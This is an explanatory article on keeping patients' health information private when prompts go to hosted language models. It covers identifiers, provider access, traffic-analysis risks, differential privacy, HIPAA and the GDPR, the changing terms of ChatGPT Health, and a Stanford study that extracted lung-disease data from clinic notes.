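# Protecting health information in prompts sent to cloud language models

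## What a health message contains and who can read it

People who ask a chatbot about their health, and hospitals that use one to summarise notes, send text over the internet to a hosted model, which is a language model that runs on a company's servers. That company is called the provider. Such messages are hard to keep private because the same few sentences often identify a person and contain the medical facts that the model needs for its answer. Some methods for separating the two change the text before it leaves the user's device, and others keep the record on the device, where a smaller local model can work on it.

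Zhong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Considerations for Patient Privacy of Large Language Models in Health Care*, reviewed 464 studies that ran language models on real patient information. In 178 studies (38.4%), the researchers did not report whether they had taken effective measures to protect that information. In 188, they did not report where the model ran, so readers cannot tell who else could have seen the records. Some of these teams may have had safeguards that they did not report.

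### The parts of a message

Consider an invented message from a patient to a hosted model:

> I am Maria Keller, 67. I had a stent put in at St Anne's three months ago and take aspirin, clopidogrel and tenofovir. Can I take ibuprofen for my knee?

A stent is a small mesh tube that holds a narrowed artery open. Aspirin and clopidogrel keep blood platelets from clumping and blocking the stent. Tenofovir is an antiviral drug, and ibuprofen is a common painkiller, one of the non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drugs (NSAIDs).

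The name is a direct identifier, a detail that identifies one person by itself. Age, hospital and operation date are quasi-identifiers, which identify a person only when combined with other details. The remaining words are either medical facts that the answer depends on or ordinary text.

| Part of the message | Type | Does the answer need it? |
|---|---|---|
| Maria Keller | Direct identifier | No |
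| 67 | Quasi-identifier, also a medical fact | Roughly |
| St Anne's | Quasi-identifier | No |
| three months ago | Quasi-identifier, also a medical fact | Roughly |
| a stent | Medical fact | Yes |
| aspirin, clopidogrel, tenofovir | Medical facts | Yes |
| ibuprofen for my knee | Medical fact | Yes, it is the question |
| I am, I had, Can I take | Ordinary text | Only as grammar |

Maria Keller could leave out her name and the hospital's, because neither affects how ibuprofen acts in her. Her age matters somewhat, as older people bleed more easily on NSAIDs, but "in my late sixties" would do as well as 67. The operation date is harder to classify, since it helps to identify her but also suggests that she is still in the months after a stent when stopping clopidogrel is risky.

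The drug names have to stay in the prompt because each drug changes the answer. According to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) prescribing information for *Plavix (clopidogrel bisulfate) tablets*, taking NSAIDs with clopidogrel raises the risk of gastrointestinal bleeding. The FDA's *Concomitant Use of Ibuprofen and Aspirin* (2006) explains that the two drugs bind at nearby sites on the same platelet enzyme, so a 400 mg dose of ibuprofen can keep low-dose aspirin from working. The FDA's *Tenofovir Disoproxil Fumarate tablets* advises patients to avoid tenofovir if they take high-dose or multiple NSAIDs, because some HIV patients who combined them have developed acute kidney failure.

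Suppose Maria, to be discreet, deletes clopidogrel and tenofovir and mentions only the aspirin. The model could then correctly repeat the FDA's consumer advice in *Information about Taking Ibuprofen and Aspirin Together* that patients can use both if they time the doses correctly. According to the 2006 paper, this means taking ibuprofen at least 30 minutes after immediate-release aspirin or at least 8 hours before it. The model might also suggest omeprazole to protect her stomach, but patients on clopidogrel should avoid omeprazole because it weakens clopidogrel's effect. The advice would be reasonable for the message the model received but poor for Maria, and nothing in the answer would alert her to the difference.

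Yet tenofovir is also the word Maria might most want to hide. Text like this is called a sensitive span. The FDA label gives two uses for the drug, HIV-1 infection and chronic hepatitis B. Maria mentions neither, so a filter that searches for disease names would find nothing to remove. But a reader who knows some pharmacology could infer that hepatitis B is likelier if her list is complete, because she lists no other antiviral and the label rules out tenofovir alone for patients with HIV-1. Maria could instead write "a medicine that can harm the kidneys", which would keep the reason for the warning and remove most of the hint about her diagnosis, but would also hide any interaction specific to tenofovir.

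Deleting the name leaves the quasi-identifiers. Suppose St Anne's places 600 stents a year, or about 50 a month. Of the 50 patients in the right month, perhaps two are women of 67, and it would be surprising if both took tenofovir. Anyone who holds the hospital's records could then identify the patient. *SoK* (Tahera, Sidhu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of privacy threats to language models in healthcare, describes attackers who do this with age, location, ethnicity or a rare condition. They improve the match by adding insurance claims, leaked registries and data from earlier hospital breaches.

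### From the device to the server

When Maria presses send, her app or browser encrypts the message with Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol that also protects online banking, using a secret key that her device and the provider's server have agreed on for the session. The message then crosses her home router, her internet company's network and perhaps several others, none of which can read it. The provider's server uses the key to decrypt the message because the model computes on the text itself. Software splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into numbers and passes the numbers through the model. TLS therefore hides the message from everyone between Maria's device and the provider's server, but not from the provider.

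Zhong and colleagues make the same point about hospitals. Researchers used to process patient data on local or tightly regulated machines, but using a cloud model often means uploading raw records to servers that the hospital does not fully control. The techniques they list as under consideration include homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on encrypted data without decrypting it, but ordinary chat services do not use it.

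The provider is therefore the first possible reader. Its employees may look at messages to investigate abuse or a fault, and automated systems may scan every message. The provider also holds details Maria never typed, such as her account's email address and her device's IP address. If she is logged in, deleting "Maria Keller" from the message hides her name from someone who sees only the text, but does little to hide her from the provider. How long the provider keeps the message depends on the product and on any contract a hospital has signed.

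An attacker who breaks into a provider's servers gets whatever is stored there, regardless of the privacy policy. Tahera and colleagues name ransomware groups and corporate or state-linked attackers as the outside threats to hospital data, and cite the WannaCry attack on Britain's National Health Service as an example. Much of the exposure they describe begins with insiders who mean no harm. Engineers keep identifiers in the data to make debugging easier, and the identifiers end up in logs and temporary files that nobody thinks of as medical records. Their account concerns hospital systems, but the same could happen at a model provider, which also has engineers and logs.

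A court can order the provider to hand over stored messages or to keep messages it would otherwise have deleted. Whatever the provider intends, privacy then depends on whether the text still exists and whether it identifies anyone.

An observer of the traffic, such as the operator of a public Wi-Fi network, sees only encrypted packets but can measure their sizes and the gaps between them. Hosted models usually stream an answer a few words at a time, so these measurements form a pattern. *Whisper Leak* (2025) presents an attack that uses classifiers trained on sequences of packet sizes and arrival times to decide whether a conversation is about one chosen sensitive topic. The attacker does not recover the words and needs no access to the server. Removing Maria's name from the message would not help against this observer, because the pattern comes from the model's answer, which would still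 be about bleeding and painkillers.

### Leakage and utility

Sanitising a message means changing it on the user's side, before it is sent, to hide sensitive details. Leakage and utility measure how well this works. Leakage is the share of hidden details that an attacker recovers from what the user sent, and utility is the quality of the model's answer to the changed message.

Suppose Maria hides four details (her name, her exact age, the hospital and tenofovir) and an attacker correctly guesses one of them from the rest of the message. Leakage is then 25%, whether the attacker guessed her age or the tenofovir, although Maria would hardly consider the two equally sensitive. The figure also depends on how capable the attacker is. *The Double-edged Sword of LLM-based Data Reconstruction* (2025) examines attacks in which a language model rebuilds sanitised words from their context, and a test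 with a weaker attacker would give a lower figure for the same text. Some details are also easy to guess without seeing the message, so a fair test needs a baseline for how often such guesses succeed.

Neither leakage nor utility means much alone, because a developer can get an excellent score on one by ignoring the other. A blank message has zero leakage but no utility, while the original message has full utility but hides nothing. Utility also depends on the question. Removing the drug names from Maria's message would worsen the answer to her question about ibuprofen, but it wouldn't affect a request to make the message sound more polite.

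*Protecting User Prompts Via Character-Level Differential Privacy* (2026) measures both privacy and usefulness. Its method randomly changes individual characters in a prompt without trying to identify which words are sensitive. In tests on emails and clinical notes with Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o mini, attackers reconstructed sensitive personal details about as rarely as random words, but recovered ordinary words far more often. This is probably because context helps a reader repair a misspelt "three months ago" much more than a misspelt surname. However, recovering ordinary words is only a stand-in for a good answer. A drug name such as tenofovir is also a rare word, so noise strong enough to hide a surname may well garble the medication list too.

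### Metric differential privacy

Leakage figures describe only attacks that someone has tried, while differential privacy offers a guarantee against any attacker, including one with unlimited computing power. Differential privacy was first designed to protect people in a dataset by requiring a computation to give nearly the same results on any two datasets that differ in one person's data. The privacy budget, ε (epsilon), sets how close the results must be, and a smaller ε means stronger privacy.

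A single message is not a dataset, and requiring that every possible message look alike would destroy its meaning. Konstantinos Chatzikokolakis and colleagues proposed a more flexible version in 2013, now known as metric differential privacy. It requires similar inputs to produce nearly indistinguishable outputs and allows distant inputs to remain distinguishable. *Spend Your Budget Wisely* (2025), which applies the idea to rewriting text, gives the definition as follows. A randomised procedure M satisfies it if, for every pair of inputs x and x′ and every output z,

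P[M(x) = z] / P[M(x′) = z] ≤ e^(ε · d(x, x′))

Here d(x, x′) is the distance between the two inputs, and P[M(x) = z] is the probability that the procedure produces z when the true input is x.

The natural distance between two ages is the number of years between them. If ε is 0.5 per year, the exponent for ages 67 and 70 is 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, so the probability of any output can differ between the two by a factor of at most e^1.5, or about 4.5. An observer who initially thought 67 and 70 equally likely could therefore become at most about 82% confident that the age was 67 rather than 70. The maximum factor is only about 1.6 for ages one year apart, but about 148 for ages ten years apart. A factor of 148 gives very little protection, so the message would still show that Maria is an older woman.

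One procedure that meets the bound adds or subtracts a random whole number of years from the true age, and each additional year of error is less likely by a factor of e^0.5. Maria's device would send her true age, 67, about 24.5% of the time and a number within three years of it about 83% of the time. If she were 70, the device would send "67" about 5.5% of the time, which is less often by the same factor of 4.5 as before.

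The guarantee weakens if Maria's device draws fresh noise for each message. With a second message, the two factors multiply, and the bound for age 67 against age 70 rises from 4.5 to e^3, or about 20. The device can avoid this by drawing the noise once and reusing the same false age.

Numbers suit the method because a small error in an age rarely changes the answer. Words are harder to handle because the distance between them usually comes from a model that places words with similar uses close together, and a word close to tenofovir may be another antiviral with different effects on the kidneys. The definition also bounds only what an observer learns from the noisy output. If Maria's device adds noise to the age but leaves "I retired two years ago" elsewhere in the message, the bound does not cover what that sentence reveals.

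### What HIPAA and the GDPR protect

In the United States the main law is the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA). Its Privacy Rule protects individually identifiable health information that "covered entities" and their "business associates" hold or transmit, according to the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) page for its *Workshop on the HIPAA Privacy Rule's De-Identification Standard*. Covered entities are mainly care providers and insurers, and business associates are contractors who handle the information for them. Whether information counts as protected health information (PHI) therefore depends on who holds it. If a nurse at St Anne's sends Maria's details to a hosted model, the details are PHI. If Maria types them into a consumer chatbot, HIPAA ordinarily does not apply, because neither she nor the chatbot's provider is acting as a covered entity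 or a business associate.

HIPAA's rules stop applying once a covered entity has de-identified the information, that is, removed or changed identifiers so that the text no longer points to a person. The regulation, which appears in the eCFR's *Other requirements relating to uses and disclosures of protected health information*, the US government's online edition of its federal rules, allows two routes. A qualified expert can determine and document that the risk of identification is very small. The other route, Safe Harbor, is a checklist of 18 kinds of identifier, which the covered entity must remove for the patient and also for the patient's relatives, employers and household members:

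- names, telephone numbers, fax numbers and email addresses
- places smaller than a state, although the first three digits of a zip code may stay if the area they cover has more than 20,000 people
- all parts of dates except the year, for dates tied to the person such as birth, admission, discharge or death, and all ages over 89
- social security, medical record, health plan, account, and certificate or licence numbers
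- serial numbers and other identifiers of vehicles (including number plates) and of devices
- web addresses and internet protocol (IP) addresses
- fingerprints, voice prints and other biometric identifiers, and full-face photographs
- any other unique number, characteristic or code

The covered entity must also have no actual knowledge that what remains could identify the person. In Maria's message, Safe Harbor removes the name and replaces "three months ago" with a year. The list doesn't explicitly include hospital names, but a hospital's name usually reveals a town, so a careful editor would remove it. The age of 67, the stent and all three drugs can stay. Safe Harbor only covers identifying details, so anyone who can still work out whose message it is will learn as much from the mention of tenofovir as they would have before.

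Where HIPAA's "minimum necessary" standard applies to PHI that has not been de-identified, a hospital must limit a disclosure to what its purpose reasonably requires, and may not send an entire medical record without specific justification. These limits do not keep the information from a court, and a covered entity that receives a warrant, subpoena or court order may presume that the document gives legal authority for the request.

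The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, covers any information about an identified or identifiable individual, whatever type of organisation holds it. It applies to companies outside the EU that offer services to people inside it. Health data includes anything that reveals a person's health status, so the mention of tenofovir in Maria's message would count even without a named disease. Under the principle of data minimisation, personal data must be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for the purpose. The GDPR also defines pseudonymisation, which means replacing identifiers with codes and keeping the key that reverses them separate and secure.

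EU institutions are now revising the regulation. Member states' governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). They want to keep the existing definition of personal data and add standards for pseudonymisation (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). They have yet to negotiate with the European Parliament.

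Maria has no duties under the GDPR when she asks about her knee, because the regulation exempts purely personal and household activity. The provider cannot rely on that exemption. The GDPR prohibits processing health data unless a listed exception applies. For a company that answers patients' questions, the obvious one is the patient's explicit consent.

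## Patients sending their records to a company: ChatGPT Health

The simplest way to handle a health message is to send everything, which gives both the model and its provider every fact the user could supply. OpenAI took this approach in 2026 with ChatGPT Health, which lets people connect their medical records and fitness data to ChatGPT so that it can use them in its answers.

OpenAI announced ChatGPT Health on 7 January 2026 for a small group of early users. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) reported that over 230 million people a week were already asking ChatGPT health questions. By July, the company's figure was more than 300 million.

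### What a user can connect

The January version accepted medical records from US care providers and data from Apple Health (the iPhone app that collects readings from watches and other apps) and several wellness services. Function supplied lab tests, and MyFitnessPal and Weight Watchers supplied nutrition data. Peloton offered workouts, AllTrails offered hikes, and Instacart offered groceries. OpenAI did not offer this version to users in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom.

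On 23 July OpenAI opened a redesigned version to adults in the United States (*Launching Health in ChatGPT*, 2026). Users could now connect Apple Health, records from supported US hospital systems, the clinic chain One Medical, and Function. Android support followed in November through Health Connect, Google's counterpart to Apple Health. *ChatGPT Health Comes to Android* (Faisal, 2026) cites OpenAI's release notes of 19 November for that change. The notes also announced the feature for the desktop app and for "dots", OpenAI's agents that keep working between conversations.

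### How a record reaches the model

Suppose Maria Keller, the patient with the stent, lives in the United States and St Anne's is one of the supported hospitals. She opens the Health tab, searches for the hospital, signs in to its patient portal and agrees to share her record. Her lab results, visit summaries and prescriptions then sync to OpenAI's systems, which can take a few minutes or longer. In January OpenAI used a health-data network called b.well as an intermediary for this step. Once the data arrives, Maria can correct her list of conditions and medications and add her family history.

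When she asks about ibuprofen, ChatGPT determines whether the connected data is relevant and, if so, retrieves what it needs for the answer. She can also type "@Health" to request this. OpenAI does not say in its help pages how much of a record the model reads for each question.

Selecting relevant facts limits what the model reads, but OpenAI already holds the rest of the record. Maria's typed message contained three drug names and a few details about herself. When she connects the portal, she gives OpenAI her whole medication list and probably the diagnosis behind the tenofovir, before she asks anything. In return, ChatGPT can warn her about clopidogrel even if she forgets to mention it. But the record may be out of date, and OpenAI warns that a medication can stay on the list after a patient stops taking it.

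Other companies may also receive some of the data. In the January version, an app the user had enabled could get relevant context from the health conversation, along with the user's IP address, device type and approximate location, according to OpenAI's *What is ChatGPT Health?*. The current version has extra checks for actions that would send health information to another connected service. OpenAI gives the example of sending a running partner a training plan based on Apple Health data.

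### How the terms changed during 2026

OpenAI changed where ChatGPT could use connected data, when it asked permission and whether conversations could train its models.

| From | Where ChatGPT can use the data | Does it ask each time? | Can conversations that use the data train models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 January | Only in a separate Health space | No, once the user has connected a source | No |
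| 23 July | Any chat | Yes, by default | No, whatever the user's settings |
| 14 September | Any chat | No, by default, for new connections | No, whatever the user's settings |
| 19 November | Any chat | No, by default | Yes, if the user's model-improvement setting is on |

In January OpenAI stored health chats, files and memories separately from everything else. (Memories are facts that ChatGPT keeps from one conversation to use in another.) Information could flow into the Health space from ordinary chats but not back out. The separation failed because early users had most of their health conversations in ordinary chats (over 70%, OpenAI reported in July). OpenAI responded by letting ChatGPT use the data anywhere, for instance to account for an allergy when suggesting a restaurant.

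The July version asked for permission before each use unless the user chose to allow it always. In its *ChatGPT release notes* for 14 September, OpenAI announced the end of that default for new connections, explaining that more than 70% of Health users had already switched the prompts off. New users who want the prompts, as a sizeable minority did, now have to find the setting.

The change to training matters most for this topic. In July OpenAI promised not to train its foundation models on connected records or on conversations that used them, "regardless of the model-training setting you choose for ChatGPT". It repeated the promise in an autumn 2026 version of its help page. OpenAI's current *Health Privacy Notice*, updated on 19 November 2026, still rules out training on synced data, but allows the company to improve its models with chats that mention this data and with material based on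 it, depending on the user's settings.

If Maria asks what her latest kidney test means, the synced result stays out of training, but the answer, which repeats the result and relates it to tenofovir, may be used. She can prevent this by turning off "Improve the model for everyone" in ChatGPT's data controls. *ChatGPT Trains on Your Chats by Default* (2026), a post on the anonymous blog The AI Downside, cites OpenAI's documentation that this setting is on by default for consumer accounts, and notes that turning it off does not affect data OpenAI has already used. The post also collects users' complaints from a discussion forum that the setting turned back on after an app update or a change of plan. OpenAI says that it respects opt-outs.

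The November terms also narrow the promise about advertising. In July the promise covered both the connected data and conversations that used that data, but the notice now rules out targeted ads only for the synced data. OpenAI still says, "We do not sell Personal Data of our users".

Deleting a record takes several steps because ChatGPT may hold the same fact in synced data, conversations and memories. According to OpenAI's current help page, *Health in ChatGPT*, the company deletes synced data within 30 days after a user disconnects a hospital. Conversations that mention the data remain until the user deletes them. ChatGPT does not create memories directly from synced data, but it can create them from a conversation about that data, so Maria would have to check its memories too. OpenAI's "locked chats", introduced in October, would hide her conversations from someone who picks up her phone,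 but would not change how long the company keeps them.

OpenAI encrypts all chats in storage and in transit and adds further encryption for connected health data. This helps protect the data from a thief who copies a disk, but not from OpenAI itself. The terms also don't rule out human readers. The notice links to an explanation of how OpenAI "uses and may review content". It also allows disclosure to vendors that provide hosting, customer service and safety monitoring, which may handle the data only on OpenAI's instructions.

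### Why HIPAA stops and which laws remain

A US patient has a right to a copy of her own record and can have it sent to an app of her choice. HIPAA protection depends on who holds the information, so her copy loses it on reaching the app, as Paubox, which sells secure email to healthcare providers, points out in *ChatGPT Health launches nationwide but medical records not HIPAA protected*. The copy at St Anne's stays covered. OpenAI agrees that HIPAA doesn't cover the patient's copy, and for its consumer product it declines to sign a business associate agreement, the contract that would bring a vendor under HIPAA. It sells hospitals a separate product that comes with one.

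Andrew Crawford of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, told Axios in *OpenAI's ChatGPT Health tools spark safety debate* (2026) that the United States has no general-purpose privacy law to fill the gap. Several narrower laws still apply:

- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a company that deceives consumers, which makes a privacy promise enforceable while it stands. In 2023 it brought a case against GoodRx, a drug-discount service, for sharing users' health information with advertising companies after promising not to.
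- The FTC's Health Breach Notification Rule requires companies that offer personal health records outside HIPAA to tell users about a breach. It covers electronic records that can draw on several sources and that the individual controls, a description that Health in ChatGPT appears to fit.
- Washington's My Health My Data Act requires consent before a company collects health data beyond what it needs to provide the service that a consumer requested. It gives consumers a right to deletion and lets them sue. Nevada has a similar law that only the state can enforce.
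- California's medical confidentiality law treats some businesses that offer software for managing one's own medical information as if they were care providers.

In its notice, OpenAI acknowledges that some of the data may fall under the Washington and Nevada laws. Washington defines consent as a clear opt-in act, so a setting that is on by default would be a weak basis for training on a Washington resident's health conversations. OpenAI may have asked for consent another way, for example when the user connected an account.

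### Court orders

The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in December 2023. The newspaper and other publishers wanted ChatGPT's logs as evidence of how often it reproduced their articles, and argued that users were deleting some of that evidence. On 13 May 2025 Ona Wang, a magistrate judge in New York, ordered OpenAI to preserve the output logs it would otherwise have deleted.

The order applied to consumer accounts (Free, Plus and Pro), the small-business Team plan and most customers of OpenAI's API. It did not apply to Enterprise and Edu accounts or to customers with zero-retention contracts. For everyone else, a chat deleted in June 2025 stayed on OpenAI's servers beyond the usual 30 days. OpenAI objected to the order but lost. Its duty to preserve new logs ended on 26 September 2025 under an agreement the court approved in October, although it had to keep the logs it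 had already saved.

In a second dispute, the publishers asked OpenAI to hand over a sample of 20 million consumer conversations from December 2022 to November 2024. Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the sample after removing identifying details, and a district judge upheld the order on 5 January 2026, two days before OpenAI announced ChatGPT Health.

Neither order exempted health conversations, so if someone on an affected plan deleted a health chat in the summer of 2025, OpenAI would have kept a copy. The sample of 20 million chats almost certainly includes medical questions, but no public evidence showed that a particular patient's conversation had been exposed through the case. Records that users connected in 2026 fall outside both the sample and the preservation period.

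The current notice permits OpenAI to disclose personal data when the law requires it or when the company believes in good faith that it does. Smalley, writing in The Record, quotes a critic who asked in January whether OpenAI would "just turn over the information" and whether it would inform the user. In the notice, OpenAI does not promise to tell users about legal demands. Deletion helps only if it happens before an order arrives. Once an order has arrived, the surest protection is that the provider never held the information.

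### Shared chats in search results

A ChatGPT user can turn a conversation into a web page and send someone the link. In 2025 OpenAI added a checkbox that made such a page discoverable, with a note in smaller type that it could then appear in web searches. On 30 July 2025 the magazine Fast Company reported that a Google search turned up nearly 4,500 shared conversations. OpenAI withdrew the option the next day, called it a short-lived experiment and worked with search engines to remove the pages.

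Fast Company found people describing addiction, abuse and serious mental health problems in the exposed conversations. The pages did not display the account holder's name, but some users had typed enough about themselves to be recognisable. They had meant the link for a friend or a colleague, and had either misread the checkbox or ticked it without thinking.

OpenAI kept the sharing button after removing the checkbox. In January 2026 it told users that they could also share Health conversations by link, though it excluded those conversations from group chats. A link is less exposed than a search result, but anyone who receives it can pass it on. Whoever opens it can also see any lab results that the conversation quotes from a connected portal.

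### Breaches and traffic analysis

In November 2025 an attacker copied data from Mixpanel, an analytics company that OpenAI used on the website for its programming interface. The data included names, email addresses, approximate locations and browser details. OpenAI said the attacker obtained no passwords, payment details or chats, so the breach did not expose health conversations. Deleting names from prompts would not have protected these customers, because the attacker took account details that they had never typed into a prompt.

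Smaller companies that resell access to the large models may be less careful. In early 2026 the news site 404 Media reported that Chat & Ask AI, an app with tens of millions of users, had left a database exposed, which let a security researcher access hundreds of millions of messages, including questions about suicide. The fault lay with the app, not with the companies whose models it used.

The traffic-analysis attack Whisper Leak worked well against most of the 28 hosted models tested. The experiment targeted questions about the legality of money laundering, so it did not show that an eavesdropper could identify health questions, but the method does not depend on the subject. OpenAI and Microsoft responded by adding random lengths of text to streamed answers to obscure the traffic pattern.

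An earlier experiment, by Nicholas Carlini and Milad Nasr in 2024, did use medical conversations. They measured small differences in how quickly models produced their answers. On open-source systems, they could tell medical advice from coding help with more than 90% precision. Their result against ChatGPT was weaker, as they could only distinguish specific messages and infer the user's language. An eavesdropper on public Wi-Fi might learn that Maria is asking about her health, but not that she takes tenofovir.

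### The argument over sharing the whole record

OpenAI's case for sharing records is that most people's test results, visit notes and prescriptions are scattered across portals and apps, and patients who retype them for each question leave things out. With the record connected, ChatGPT can compare a new result with earlier ones or summarise what has changed since the last appointment. An early user, Blake, told OpenAI that it had turned several overlapping conditions into "a clear timeline" to share with a physical therapist.

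An accurate record would also have made up for Maria's discreet message, the one without clopidogrel.

It is harder to say how much connecting a record improves answers in general. OpenAI reports that more than 260 physicians helped it evaluate health answers, and that every GPT-5.6 model beat GPT-5.5 on HealthBench Professional, its test of difficult health tasks. Those results compare one model with another. To measure the benefit of connecting a record, OpenAI would need to ask the same model the same patients' questions with and without their records, and its launch announcements include no such comparison. The trial would also need a third condition in which patients supplied only the few relevant facts, since a short list of current medications might provide most of the benefit.

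The other half of the case is that users have control. They choose which accounts to connect and can disconnect them at any time. b.well's *With New Tech Comes Curiosity and Questions* argues that people can give meaningful consent if an app makes clear what data it will access, who will see it, how the app will use it and for how long. The company adds that some consumer privacy rights cover areas that HIPAA does not. b.well makes money by connecting records, but its point about rights is sound, as Washington's law gives patients more say over deletion than HIPAA does. There is also an argument from autonomy, since the record is about Maria and she may reasonably decide that a better answer is worth the exposure.

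Critics doubt that settings give patients control when the company can change them. In the Electronic Privacy Information Center's *ChatGPT Health feature draws concern from privacy critics over sensitive medical data* (2026), senior counsel Sara Geoghegan called it "dangerous" to take records out of HIPAA's protection. She said that OpenAI could change its terms at any time, and it did so within the year. She also said that only OpenAI's own promises bound it, but consumer protection and state health-data laws bind it as well.

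Crawford was worried about advertising. In a statement to Healthcare Innovation for *Will Users Share More Personal Health Data With ChatGPT Health?*, he called for an "airtight" separation between health data and the memories that ChatGPT forms in other conversations. OpenAI's July redesign weakened that separation by allowing a conversation about a connected record to create memories that affect unrelated chats. Users can restore some of the separation by keeping health questions in a project with its own memory, if they know the option exists.

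In 2024 the FTC warned companies that quietly loosening their privacy terms to train AI on data they already held could be unfair or deceptive. OpenAI published its November change and offers an opt-out. But if Maria had connected her record in August, she would have been promised that no setting could expose her conversations to training. To keep them out of training now, she would have to learn of the change and check the setting herself.

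## Hospitals sending notes under contract: the Stanford lung disease study

Maria had to accept OpenAI's terms as they stood, and they changed within months. A hospital can sign a contract with the provider before sending anything, and the provider cannot later loosen it by updating a web page.

*Evaluation of Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction* (Chen, Maddali and colleagues, 2026) describes how a Stanford team sent language models notes under contract from its clinic for interstitial lung disease (ILD), a group of conditions that inflame or scar the lungs. Doctors who keep a registry of these patients have to read long notes to fill in a few fields, and the team wanted to know whether language models could do the reading.

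### What the team sent

The team took the most recent clinic note of each of 100 patients, with a median length of 1,788 words, and asked 12 models ten yes/no questions about each note, including whether the patient had interstitial lung disease (ILD) and whether they had ever been hospitalized for a breathing problem. Ten of the 12 were hosted models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and the other two ran on a machine at Stanford.

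The notes went to the providers without full de-identification. Software first removed names, birth dates and medical record numbers using regular expressions, which match text of a given shape, such as a run of digits after "MRN". Chen and colleagues call this an extra precaution and say that it would not satisfy HIPAA by itself, because such patterns fail easily on free text. The patterns covered only three of Safe Harbor's 18 kinds of identifier, so any visit date, home town or daughter's phone number in a note would have stayed.

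Lung notes also contain many quasi-identifiers that doctors need. Inhaled dust and bird proteins can cause ILD, so specialists ask about jobs, pets and damp houses. A note about a retired shipyard welder who breeds pigeons might identify him to anyone in his town, but both details matter for the diagnosis.

A drug name can reveal the diagnosis, as with Maria's tenofovir. One of the team's prompts told the model to answer "yes" to ILD if the patient takes nintedanib or pirfenidone, two drugs that slow lung scarring.

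### What a business associate agreement requires

The notes were still PHI when they left Stanford, and the team relied on business associate agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to send them lawfully. HIPAA requires a hospital to have such an agreement before a contractor handles PHI on its behalf. The provider may use the information only as the contract permits or the law requires. It must protect the data, report breaches and unauthorised uses to the hospital, and hold its own subcontractors to the same restrictions. When the contract ends, it must return or destroy the data if feasible. The US health department can fine a provider that breaks these rules, but patients cannot sue under HIPAA.

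HIPAA does not stop a provider from storing notes while the contract runs. To prevent this, a hospital needs a zero-retention term, which requires the provider to discard each prompt and answer once it has returned the answer. Chen and colleagues write that a business associate agreement allows for zero retention and keeps the data out of training, but they do not publish the contracts or say whether the providers kept any exceptions. Customers with zero-retention terms were exempt from the 2025 order to preserve ChatGPT logs.

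*Bridging the gap* (Workum, van de Sande and colleagues, 2025), a set of recommendations from Dutch intensive-care doctors, had urged hospitals to put both promises in their contracts. It also said that HIPAA and the GDPR forbid disclosing patient information to the companies that host models. That is too strong, because both laws allow a hospital to use a contractor under a suitable contract.

Even under such a contract, the provider's server decrypts the note, so a dishonest employee or an intruder with access at that moment could read it. The hospital could then seek compensation, but the patient's information would already be exposed. The hospital also can't check directly that the provider has deleted anything, so it depends on audits and the provider's assurances.

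Stanford's ethics board waived patient consent because the study reviewed existing records and posed minimal risk. Chen and colleagues state that they shared no HIPAA information with outside investigators or sources, which makes sense only if a model provider under contract doesn't count as an outside source.

### What the hospital gateways add

For nine of the ten hosted models, the researchers sent their requests through one of two gateways that Stanford Health Care runs. A gateway is a hospital-controlled server that forwards staff requests to a provider. A hospital can use one to limit staff to approved models, keep the provider's passwords off individual laptops and record who sent what. It also gives staff an alternative to pasting notes into a personal chatbot account, where no agreement applies.

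The Stanford gateways forwarded requests for OpenAI's models to Microsoft's Azure cloud and requests for Claude to Amazon's Bedrock service. The paper names agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, although Microsoft and Amazon ran the servers that received these notes. Chen and colleagues say agreements covered every model they used, so Stanford presumably had terms with the cloud companies too. A hospital that copies this arrangement needs to check which company's machines will process the text, because an agreement with the model's developer may not cover the company that hosts the model.

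Gateways have drawbacks. Stanford's gateway did not report which version of an OpenAI model had answered, so another team could not repeat the test exactly. A gateway that logs full prompts also creates one more copy of each note, and Tahera and colleagues found that insiders forget about this kind of file. Unless the hospital adds a filter, the provider receives the same words as it would without the gateway.

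### What staying local cost

The two local models were gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, open-weight models that OpenAI released in August 2025 and that anyone can download and run. Three ILD doctors each answered the questions, then met to agree on an answer key for scoring the models. Each model answered every question ten times, and the table gives the average.

| Who answered | Where it ran | Accuracy | Share of true "yes" answers found |
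|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | Local | 97.5% | 97.0% |
| o1 | Hosted | 97.3% | 94.8% |
| o3-mini | Hosted | 97.2% | 95.3% |
| gpt-oss-20b | Local | 97.0% | 96.5% |
| o1-mini | Hosted | 96.6% | 93.7% |
| Three ILD doctors (average) | n/a | 96.2% | not given |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Hosted | 95.5% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | Hosted | 95.5% | 90.3% |
| GPT-4 | Hosted | 94.4% | 94.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | Hosted | 94.2% | 87.5% |
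| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Hosted | 92.0% | 79.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | Hosted | 90.6% | 81.1% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Hosted | 70.2% | 93.8% |

On this task, the larger local model was as accurate as the best hosted model. It made about 25 mistakes per 1,000 answers and the hosted model about 27, a difference too small to be meaningful. The local model missed fewer true cases but flagged slightly more false ones, which suits a registry where a doctor will check the entries anyway.

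The team ran the models locally on Nvidia H100 processors, which sell for tens of thousands of dollars each. The larger model needed two and the smaller one fitted on a single processor. By the paper's estimates, asking a hosted model all ten questions once would cost between half a cent and about a dollar per note, or at most about $105 for all 100 notes. Using a hosted model under contract is therefore far cheaper for a single small registry. A hospital that already owns the processors, or can share them among many projects, could keep its notes in-house for little extra.

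The team tested the hosted models in February and March 2025 and the local ones at least five months later, which gave the local models an advantage. Stronger hosted models have come out since, but even a perfect model would beat gpt-oss-120b by only 2.5 points, and part of that gap comes from the notes. Models generally did worst when asked whether symptoms had progressed, because doctors had copied old text forward and some notes contained contradictions. The team also refined its prompts on GPT-4o, which may have favoured OpenAI's models, including the two local ones.

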